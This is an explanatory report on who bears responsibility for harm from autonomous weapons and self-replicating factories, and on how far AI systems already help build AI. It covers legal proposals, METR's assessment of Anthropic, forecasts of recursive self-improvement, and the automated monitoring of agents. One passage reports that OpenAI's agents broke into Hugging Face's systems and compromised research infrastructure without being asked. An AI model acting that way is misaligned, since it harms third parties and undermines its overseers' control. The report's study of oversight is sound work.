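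The officer might still be able to take responsibility voluntarily. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying that they do, much as a patient can permit an operation by consenting to it. It defends a modest version of the idea, in which people make themselves answerable for the harm, even after it has happened. That seems right, and it would help the families of the ambulance crew by giving them someone to question. But as with Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit, volunteering would not make the officer blameworthy.

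Blycha and colleagues propose a legal registry, of their own design, that ties every AI agent to an identified person or company. Their definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons and agents that other agents create. The same person or company would be responsible for an agent and all its registered copies and helpers. Because agents can multiply too quickly for anyone to approve each new copy, the responsible person would set limits in advance and handle the requests that fall outside them. If those requests came in faster than the person could review them, the system would restrict the agents or stop them from multiplying.

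This is more realistic than requiring 1,000 signatures a day, and it always gives investigators somewhere to start. It would be too weak as a rule for launching weapons, because the person would again be making only general decisions. An army could use the registry for the factories and still require an officer to decide on each launch.

A name in a military file also does not help the public much if the file is secret. Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber weapon. The body could question the weapon's reviewers in closed session, since a false written report is easier to produce than consistent false testimony. Governments could adopt the same procedure for weapon factories, but they would first have to change some laws. Of the six democratic oversight bodies that Malik and colleagues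 examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notification today, often because the statutes that give these bodies access to secrets exclude particular operations.

### Forbidding successors that nobody approved

A government could also forbid machines to build or start other machines without a person's approval. The law of agency has a similar rule for human agents, such as an estate agent acting for a seller, who normally may not pass the job to somebody else without the client's permission. Blycha and colleagues point out that this rule does not apply to AI agents, which are not agents in the legal sense. But they think the reason for the rule may apply even more strongly to AI agents, because software can create more helpers than any client could review.

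Such a ban would make blame much easier to establish, because we would not have to argue about what the founder could foresee ten generations ahead. A founder who let the first factory start a second without permission would have done wrong before anyone died. Drunk driving laws work similarly, since prosecutors need not show that the driver could foresee hitting a particular cyclist.

Human approval will improve on the 60% in the example only if the person checks that each new factory still has the limit. That check provides the kind of protection in the table's last column, whereas approving all ten generations on the first day would provide none. The rule would also need to define a successor, because the owner of a factory that replaces its own software and half its robots over a year could claim that it is still the factory people approved. Requiring approval for any change that could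 affect what the weapons attack, or the limits on them, would be safer than relying on the word "new".

Blycha and colleagues propose rules on how many copies an agent may make, how many generations of copies it may have, and which computers they may run on. Banks, airlines and other firms would refuse to deal with unregistered copies. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still copy a freely downloadable model onto hardware outside the system. The rules would only reduce what that copy could get from participants in the system. This is a serious weakness for controlling weapons, because a state or militia that already has its factory and explosives may not need a bank.

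A careful founder could also comply with the ban and still have a machine break it. Perhaps nobody would then be to blame for the unapproved successor, but officials would have a clear duty to shut it down once they found it. Anyone who discovered it and let it run would be much more to blame than the founder.

### Paying without fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law on defective products, is a useful civil model for liability without fault. It lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer for death, injury and some other losses if they show that a product was defective and caused the damage, even if they can't show that the manufacturer was careless. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come on the market or into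 service after that date.

Several of the directive's rules would suit a factory run by machines. It covers software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that it treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A manufacturer must be a natural or legal person, so a company could not claim that its factory was the manufacturer. The definition also includes someone who *has* a product designed or made, which would fit an owner who leaves both tasks to machines. Blycha and colleagues note that when a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release.

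But the directive would rarely help the ambulance crew's families. It covers products that businesses supply commercially in the European Union, and an army that fires a munition is not supplying anyone with a product. The families might try to sue a company that sold the weapon to the army, but they would still need a court to apply the law of an EU country, which is unlikely if the deaths happened in a war elsewhere.

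A law for machine-built weapons would also need to change two features of the directive. The directive generally excuses manufacturers if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That would defeat many claims over a surprising tenth-generation design, where such a law would matter most. Victims must also normally prove a defect, though a court can presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Crootof's proposal for war torts is simpler for victims here, because they would claim from the state for the harm itself.

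Whichever rule a government chose, someone would have to be able to pay. The founder's company might not last through ten generations of factories. The law could require the founder to buy insurance or deposit money before starting the first factory, and to add more before each new generation. Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage the use of AI agents if companies have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. That would be a real loss in the case of an office assistant, but if no insurer would cover a chain of self-starting weapon factories at an affordable price, that would be a good reason not to start one.

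### Sanctions on the machine

There may be no founder, owner or insurer left. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, no responsible person can be found.

Existing law offers no way to put the system itself on trial. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses AI agents and crime, notes that an AI cannot be legally responsible for its actions because it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. Leibo and colleagues would let lawmakers grant an AI part of legal personhood. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI system could face sanctions without having a right to vote and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

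Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind several companies. If the owner does not come forward to defend the ship and settle the claim, the court can have it sold to pay the victims. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an AI system's money or "arrest" its software.

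This could work for a factory, which has machinery that a court can sell, but hardly for a fire-and-forget munition, which has usually destroyed itself by the time anyone could arrest it. Software is also easier to copy than a ship, so seizing one copy may achieve little if others keep running. A court can only arrest what the police or the army can reach, so stopping a factory that is behind enemy lines or can defend itself is a military problem.

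Courts could seize the factory without blaming it, just as they can arrest a ship without believing that it feels guilty. Seizure gives victims some money and takes a dangerous thing out of use, which are good enough reasons to allow it. The danger is that governments and companies would find it convenient to have a machine to blame. Kneer and Christen's participants were already willing to hold an AI pilot morally responsible, and giving such systems a legal status could encourage people to do so. A law that allowed courts to seize the factory should therefore state that the families can still sue its founder and that prosecutors can still charge anyone who left it running.

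## AI systems that help build AI systems: how much they do alone, and forecasts

AI companies already use AI systems to help build newer ones, though the factories that start other factories are imaginary. Software suits this better than any physical product because a program can write code, run it and correct the errors without a workshop or parts. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026.

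Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. People are more likely to hand over decisions one at a time, as the ministry did in the ambulance example, so it helps to know which ones they have handed over so far.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of what it calls the R&D Automation Index. The company gathered records of its internal work, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack, and had its own AI models rate how much of the work Claude was doing. The ratings follow a scale from AL0 to AL5, which the research group Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes four of the levels:

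| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People do the work without AI |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use, with no human involvement |

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated under close direction (AL3) on roughly two thirds of all the work. Anthropic found no measured area at AL5.

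The word "leads" is easy to misread. If an engineer tells Claude to find out why a program keeps crashing, and Claude diagnoses and fixes the fault under the engineer's supervision, Claude has led the task, even though the engineer chose the problem and could have rejected the solution.

The jump from 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have pushed them over it. The index measures shares of work, and a quarter of the work could produce much more or less than a quarter of the progress.

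Another weakness is that the raters were Anthropic's own models. They might overrate Claude's part or miss an unrecorded correction that a supervisor made in conversation. An outside group could test this by having people rate a sample of the same records.

### The help that OpenAI's agents needed

Eleven days before Anthropic published its index, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

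By mid-August, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves on a computer) were working 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. Until June, people had worked more hours than the agents. Hours are a poor measure of contribution, though, because an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds to the total.

OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. An intervention could be a trivial clarification or the discovery of a fatal mistake, so this figure doesn't measure how much people contributed.

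When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a very small fraction. This fits the company's statement that people still set its research priorities, but supports it less than it appears to, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines.

### Outside researchers set the question

How well agents work alone is easier to judge when someone outside the company sets the task. CRUX, a Princeton-based project, gives agents long, messy assignments. Its researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do in practice, because they favour precise tasks that a computer can grade. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), an agent in the first CRUX study built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. Developing the app cost $25 and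 took 45 minutes, but the whole exercise cost about $1,000.

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues from the same project published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

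The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The researchers who wrote them knew the questions better than anyone, though they may have favoured their own approach. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, these agents could do the engineering for a research project but did not produce research that experts accepted.

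### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

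METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The table compares the growth rate of scores since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

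| Method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons why the last figure is lower than the first. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its documentation for a recent model, Haiku 5.5, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released.

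METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled, the simplest reading is that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

AI mostly contributed by assisting people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

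Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish argues that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster too. That is a reasonable worry, but without the evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgement about data that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

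METR's access was still valuable, because Anthropic's own public reporting had been too reassuring. A May review by METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The review criticised the sample size and framing of the report's staff survey, and pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before fully automating it. METR later found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

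### Why much faster researchers may only double the pace

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast.

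Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this kind of problem. If *p* is the share of the original working time that a tool speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

Suppose half the time needed to develop a new model goes to work that AI speeds up by a factor of 12, and the other half goes to waiting for experiments to finish and for people to make decisions. The overall speedup is then 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8. The table gives more examples, all illustrative.

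| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that share becomes 12 times faster | Overall speedup if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |

In the bottom right case, the remaining 5% of the original work takes up all the time. If that 5% is people checking results, a company could double its pace again by halving the checks. Human approval therefore takes up a larger share of a company's time as the rest of the work gets faster, and competition gives the company a reason to drop it. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks hardest to automate in its own research to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

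A useful new tool could double the pace of AI progress once and then leave it there. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to help enough that the next one takes less time than the last, even though the next one is usually harder to find. If the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, any number of improvements would fit into 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. If each takes 110% as long instead, progress slows down even though AI is helping.

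METR's estimate of a doubling is compatible with both possibilities. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time, and it saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But Infobae notes that METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

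### What people still decide

Besides the work itself, building an AI system requires someone to choose the goal, approve the result and decide whether to release it. The table combines what the two companies report.

| Part of the process | What AI systems do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Very little high-level planning | Set research priorities |
| Doing the work | Write most of the code at Anthropic, and help to run experiments and fix faults | Direct the agents, and step in during longer tasks |
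| Approving the result | Monitor agents' actions and block some of them | Judge which ideas and results to pursue |
| Releasing the system | Nothing that either company reports | Decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy it |

So people still make the decisions that matter most for responsibility. These companies are like the ministry whose factory designs and builds munitions but leaves the launch to an officer.

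However, people no longer approve most individual steps. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Checking each decision for ten seconds would take about 17,000 people working full time. According to Mint, automated monitoring examines every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system looks at transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of the most serious cases.

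An engineer who approves a finished program may therefore know little about how the agents arrived at it. Good tests can make up for much of this, as they can for a munition designed by a machine. A greater worry is that agents can do things nobody asked for along the way, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

People at OpenAI could still stop the machines, but only after agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. When OpenAI discovered this, it temporarily shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

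Stopping one AI system may not slow the development of others. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that OpenAI allocated to training models of that class fell by 59.2%, but its researchers used more for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. To halt a whole programme, an official would have to restrict more than the system that caused alarm.

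### Four forecasts of four different events

The best-known prediction about an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement comes from Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic. The Decoder reported that he gave odds on this in May 2026.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, which it describes as working "under human supervision". The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that can take over all the programming at a leading AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of people with strong forecasting records about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

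| Forecast | Event | Date or odds |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI can do all the programming at a leading AI company | Median of 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2030 for Eli Lifland |
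| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for the skilled forecasters |

Clark's forecasts imply about a 43% chance of it happening in 2028 if it hasn't happened before then (30 of the remaining 70 percentage points), assuming his "by 2027" means by the end of that year. The experts' two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%).

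Much of this disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events. An automated coder can write any program but may still need a person to decide which programs are worth writing. OpenAI's automated researcher would do more of the thinking, with people supervising. In Clark's forecast, no people are involved. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI also requires AI to beat excellent lawyers, accountants and architects at their jobs. An AI system could fail to do that and still be very good at building other AI systems.

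The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether recent trends will continue. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and assumes this length doubles every four to four and a half months. Most of the institute's experts seem to expect progress to slow, although the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

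The panel also answered before METR published its findings about Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the doubled pace is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He says a "naive extrapolation" suggests full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. But this extrapolation assumes that the loop sustains itself, which METR could not establish.

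Clark and OpenAI know about unreleased models that outside forecasters don't, so their views deserve attention. But they also have reasons to sound confident. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and companies can set target dates to motivate staff. Companies might also deliberately slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged in September.

Better evidence would help to settle some of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. It warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic has promised to let several outside organisations place evaluators inside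 the company, with access comparable to its employees'. If these evaluators can publish more than METR could, forecasters will not have to guess as much.

None of the four forecasts is about weapons. If an AI system built its successor without human help, the successor would still be on a company's computers, where people could decide not to release it. For it to become an autonomous weapon that no person had approved, someone or something would have to produce the hardware, connect the software to it and let the weapon launch. Producing the hardware depends on factories, and whether the weapon can launch depends on what an army allows.

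An army could give up the launch decision long before any of these events, since landmines and simple sentry guns need no AI research. Predicting when machines will deploy weapons by themselves therefore means asking what defence ministries are likely to buy and permit, which none of the four forecasts covers.

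## Factories where machines make machines, and what they still need from people

To build a weapon by themselves, machines would have to make or obtain motors, circuit boards and explosives, then assemble them. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. Engineers have since studied what such a machine would need from outside, and today's most automated factories still get much of it from people.

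### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann's machine has four parts:

- The constructor builds any machine for which it has a description, if the components are available.
- The copier duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The controller runs the constructor, then the copier, puts the new description into the new machine and switches it on.
- The description contains the instructions for building the constructor, the copier and the controller.

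*Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), a chapter of a NASA study that Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath edited, retells his informal version. A machine carrying a description of itself on a memory tape moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. After assembling a second machine, it copies the tape into it. The last instruction on the tape is to activate the new machine.

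People used to object that no machine could contain a complete description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice. Call the constructor, copier and controller A, B and C, and their description D(A + B + C). The whole machine is then

A + B + C + D(A + B + C)

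The constructor follows the description to build a second A + B + C. The copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it, so the description doesn't have to describe itself. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide.

If the constructor bends an arm on a new machine, that machine can still build others with straight arms, because its description is correct. But if the copier garbles the description, every later generation inherits the error. Someone who started a chain of weapon factories would therefore need to check each new factory's description as well as its machinery.

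Von Neumann later proved the idea for a machine on an imaginary grid, where each square can be in one of 29 states. The proof shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but it reveals little about real factories, because his machine doesn't have to make or find its parts. *Replicating Systems Concepts* mentions a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. That robot would also be "reproducing", so a claim that robots build robots means little until we know what they start with.

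### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA at the University of Santa Clara considered a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, spread out to a width of 120 metres, and use sunlight and minerals from the lunar soil to make 100 tons of its own components a year. The team called the design a proof of principle and its figures crude estimates.

If the first year is spent setting up the seed factory and every factory then builds one copy of itself a year, there will be 512 factories after ten working years. The team also calculated a faster case, in which all the factories work together on one copy at a time, and got more than 12,000 in the same period. That assumes 1,000 factories could finish a new one in under nine hours, which is hard to believe when ore and machinery have to be moved across the Moon.

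The main obstacle is what the team called closure, which is a system's ability to supply everything it needs to reproduce. It has three forms:

- Matter closure means that the system can obtain and shape all its own materials and parts.
- Energy closure means that it can generate enough power of the right kind.
- Information closure means that it can direct the whole process without outside control.

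Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90–96% matter closure was possible for particular products. The remaining "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, would come from Earth.

The last few per cent of closure would require processing much more lunar soil because some elements are rare in it. The team compared three lists of materials that a factory might need. Processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product would give more than 90% closure for all three. Full closure would take 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product for a factory made of 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one made of 84.

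Adding a machine to make a missing part, such as a ball bearing, can also create a need for new parts, because the machine has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, *m* new kinds. If *m* is below 1, the total is 1,000 / (1 − *m*), which is 2,000 kinds when *m* is 0.5 and 10,000 when it is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

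*Self-replicating systems*, a NASA memorandum by Vontiesenhausen and Darbro from the same year, also analysed closure. According to the NASA team's summary, it argues that all existing machines consist of a finite number of kinds of part, and that one machine can often make several kinds, so a finite set of machines can make them all. This is right, and world industry as a whole already makes them all with people's help. But the argument doesn't show how small such a set could be, and the team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

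### Why 95% closure is not independence

Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 95% of a copy of itself by weight, and the other 5 tons must be imported. Its owner has stockpiled 50 tons of imported parts, enough for ten copies. If the number of factories doubles in each round of copying, each round needs twice the imports of the one before.

| Round | New factories | Imports needed at 95% closure (tons) | Imports needed at 99% closure (tons) |
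|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 16 |
| 6 | 32 | 160 | 32 |
| 10 | 512 | 2,560 | 512 |

At 95% closure, the stockpile lasts for three full rounds and runs out during the fourth. Raising closure to 99% makes it last for five times as many copies but adds only two full rounds.

Measuring a factory's self-sufficiency by weight also understates its dependence on outside supplies. A control chip may weigh a few grams, so a factory could make 99.99% of its own weight and still produce nothing without imported chips.

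This dependence affects who is to blame. In the example of ten generations of weapon factories, the founder's decision to start the first factory might be the last one a person made. But if each generation needs imported chips, the suppliers can stop the chain long after the founder has gone, and they may know more than the founder did about what the latest factories are making. A supplier who learns that the factories' weapons are attacking towns and keeps shipping chips deserves blame.

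But suppliers often don't know where their products end up, as the commercial computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone illustrates. A machine could also order the chips from a company whose software accepts the order, so no person considers the sale.

A government could deliberately keep closure incomplete. The NASA team discussed selling "mule" factories, which make products but lack some software or process they need to reproduce. It expected a black market in kits that restore the missing element, and doubted that any government or company could hold back the technology for long. Software is easy to copy, so withholding a part that is hard to make would probably work better.

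### Robot factories in Japan and China

The Japanese industrial robot maker FANUC is a common example of machines making machines. According to FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, machines receive, cut, finish and inspect metal parts for robots, and a conveyor takes the parts to the robot factory next door. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* adds that the machining can run unattended at night and over weekends.

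Industrial Automation India, a trade publication, writes that FANUC's robots assemble other robots, while people design, program, maintain and supervise the systems. The source of this claim is unclear. FANUC's own page describes robots doing assembly work in several of its factories, but for the robot factory it mentions only automatic transport and testing. FANUC sells robots, so it would probably advertise it if robots did all the assembly there. The page also describes workers and robots working together to assemble heavy parts for other machines.

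A newer example is a plant in Liuzhou, China, where UBTECH began making humanoid robots on 12 September 2026. UBTECH says the plant "fully realises" robots building robots, according to Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*. Its robots unload, stack and carry materials. Final assembly uses robotic arms, but also power-assist manipulators, lifting aids that a worker normally guides by hand.

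*Роботы делают роботов* (MixNews, 2026), a Russian-language report, notes that people and machines work together at the plant, and that UBTECH has not disclosed how much the robots do by themselves. The planned output is consistent with a plant that runs on human working hours. The line should finish a robot every ten minutes and produce more than 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days, whereas a plant running day and night could make more than 50,000 a year. Limited demand or a shortage of parts could also explain the lower planned output.

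The table combines the two companies' accounts. Most of the middle column rests on what the companies say about themselves.

| Step | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Simulate the product and the production line | Decide what to make and design it with the software's help |
| Parts supply | Cut metal parts at FANUC, and move materials at both companies | Run the outside firms that supply other parts |
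| Assembly | Part of the work, in shares that neither company gives | The rest |
| Repair | Change their own batteries, in the case of one UBTECH model | Maintain and mend the machines |
| Inspection | Run each finished robot through automatic tests | Set the standard, and probably deal with robots that fail |
| Software loading | Download settings from a server, for one type of FANUC machine | Write the programs and choose the settings |
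| Release | Move finished robots into storage at UBTECH | Presumably decide what to ship |

There is better evidence that humanoid robots can do narrow factory jobs. MixNews cites a report by BMW, a customer of the robot's maker, that a robot loaded metal parts for welding and helped make more than 30,000 cars during ten months of 2025. This work is useful, but it is much easier than finding out why a welding machine has stopped.

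Unlike Calderonio's imagined factory, these plants need people for more than pressing the start button. Some people do work that robots can't yet do, including much of the repair work. Others make checks that the company wants a person to make, such as whether a robot is fit to ship. Better robots could replace the first group, but a manager could remove the second at any time.

### Drones

Small attack drones are much simpler than humanoid robots, but people still do much of the work of making them. Many of Ukraine's wartime drones are built in workshops where people solder motors to circuit boards, screw them to a frame, load the flight software and test the drone. The motors, cameras and chips often come from China. Soldiers usually attach the explosive charge shortly before the flight.

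Machines could take over most of the soldering and testing, as they have in telephone factories. People still assemble by hand partly because designs change quickly in response to enemy jamming, and workers can switch to a new design without anyone reprogramming a production line. An army that settled on one design would have more reason to automate.

Who fits the explosive charge matters more for responsibility than who does the soldering. A soldier who arms a drone knows that it is a weapon and roughly where it will fly, whereas a worker at a chip factory may know neither. If a machine armed the drone, the last person to handle it might be someone who packed it into a box weeks earlier.

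Computers can already do some of the design. In 2006 NASA flew a radio antenna whose bent-wire shape came from a program that generated and tested many variations. Engineers decided what the antenna needed to do and tested it before the flight. In 1980 the NASA team expected this division of work to spread until a person "merely defines the functional specifications" and a computer works out the rest. A weapon designed this way would still have human approval if a person had to accept the test results.

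### How fast robots could multiply

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* bases its estimates on past surges in demand, such as mobilisation in the Second World War and drone production since the invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. For robots, that would mean production doubling every 5 to 8 months for four-legged models and every 10 to 16 months for more established types. These figures imply that production now doubles about every 11 months for four-legged models and every 22 months for the established types.

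Epoch AI does not know whether these precedents are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. They also describe growth that relied on people to build and run the factories, so they are not estimates of how fast machines could reproduce by themselves.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks what would happen if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. He concludes from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or grow about a thousandfold in a decade.

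In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder asks how quickly industries could reproduce the equipment they use if labour were free. He works this out from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others.

In a much simpler model, machinery worth $100 produces new machinery worth $70 a year, after paying for materials and wear, and all of the new machinery goes into further production. Output then grows at a rate *r* of 0.7 a year, so it doubles every ln 2 / *r* years, or about once a year.

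New factories take time to build, however. If there is a delay of *L* years before new machinery starts to produce, the growth rate *g* is lower, because the machinery starting up today came from the smaller economy of *L* years ago:

g = r × e^(−gL)

Epoch AI reports that factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months to build, and sometimes 6 to 9, while most Western countries need two years or more. The table shows the effect of such delays in the simple model. The results are illustrative and are not Binder's.

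| Delay before new machinery produces anything | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years |
| 6 months | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years |

Delays therefore slow the growth without preventing it. Binder also argues that annual doubling is possible even with heavy regulation, and that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. A shortage can still cause years of delay, however, because new mines are slow to open. Binder thinks competition would make it difficult for anyone to hold back, and that physical output matters for military power. This is plausible for rival states.

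Free labour is the most doubtful assumption, because it requires machines to do practically everything. If every product still needed 5% of the human labour it takes now, the same number of workers could support at most 20 times the present output, and annual doubling would end after a little over four years. The remaining human labour would limit growth just as imported parts limit the lunar factory.

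Old forecasts are another reason for caution. In 1980, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro presented a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate self-replicating systems, and nobody has built the lunar factory. The programme never received the funding it needed, so this is weak evidence about what is technically possible. But the NASA team also expected some tasks to be harder to automate than people thought, and repair seems to be one of them.

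### The human steps that remain before a machine-built weapon

A machine can count as machine-built without full closure, as long as no person approves any step from its design to its activation. People who mined its copper or made its chips for general sale have not approved a weapon. But machines must do most of the making. If people built a complete drone and a robot added only the fuse, calling the drone machine-built would be as misleading as saying that the robot reproduces.

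| Human step | Why a person does it now | What would remove the person |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the design | Armies require tests and reviews | A decision to let software judge the tests |
| Assembly and repair | Robots can't do all of it cheaply or well | Better robots |
| Accepting finished weapons | The buyer wants someone to vouch for them | A decision to rely on automatic inspection |
| Choosing the settings | Commanders want to control where and what the weapon attacks | A decision to let a machine choose |
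| Arming | It is delicate and dangerous work, and a last safety check | Better machines and a decision to use them |
| Launching | Commanders want to decide on each attack | A decision to let a machine launch |

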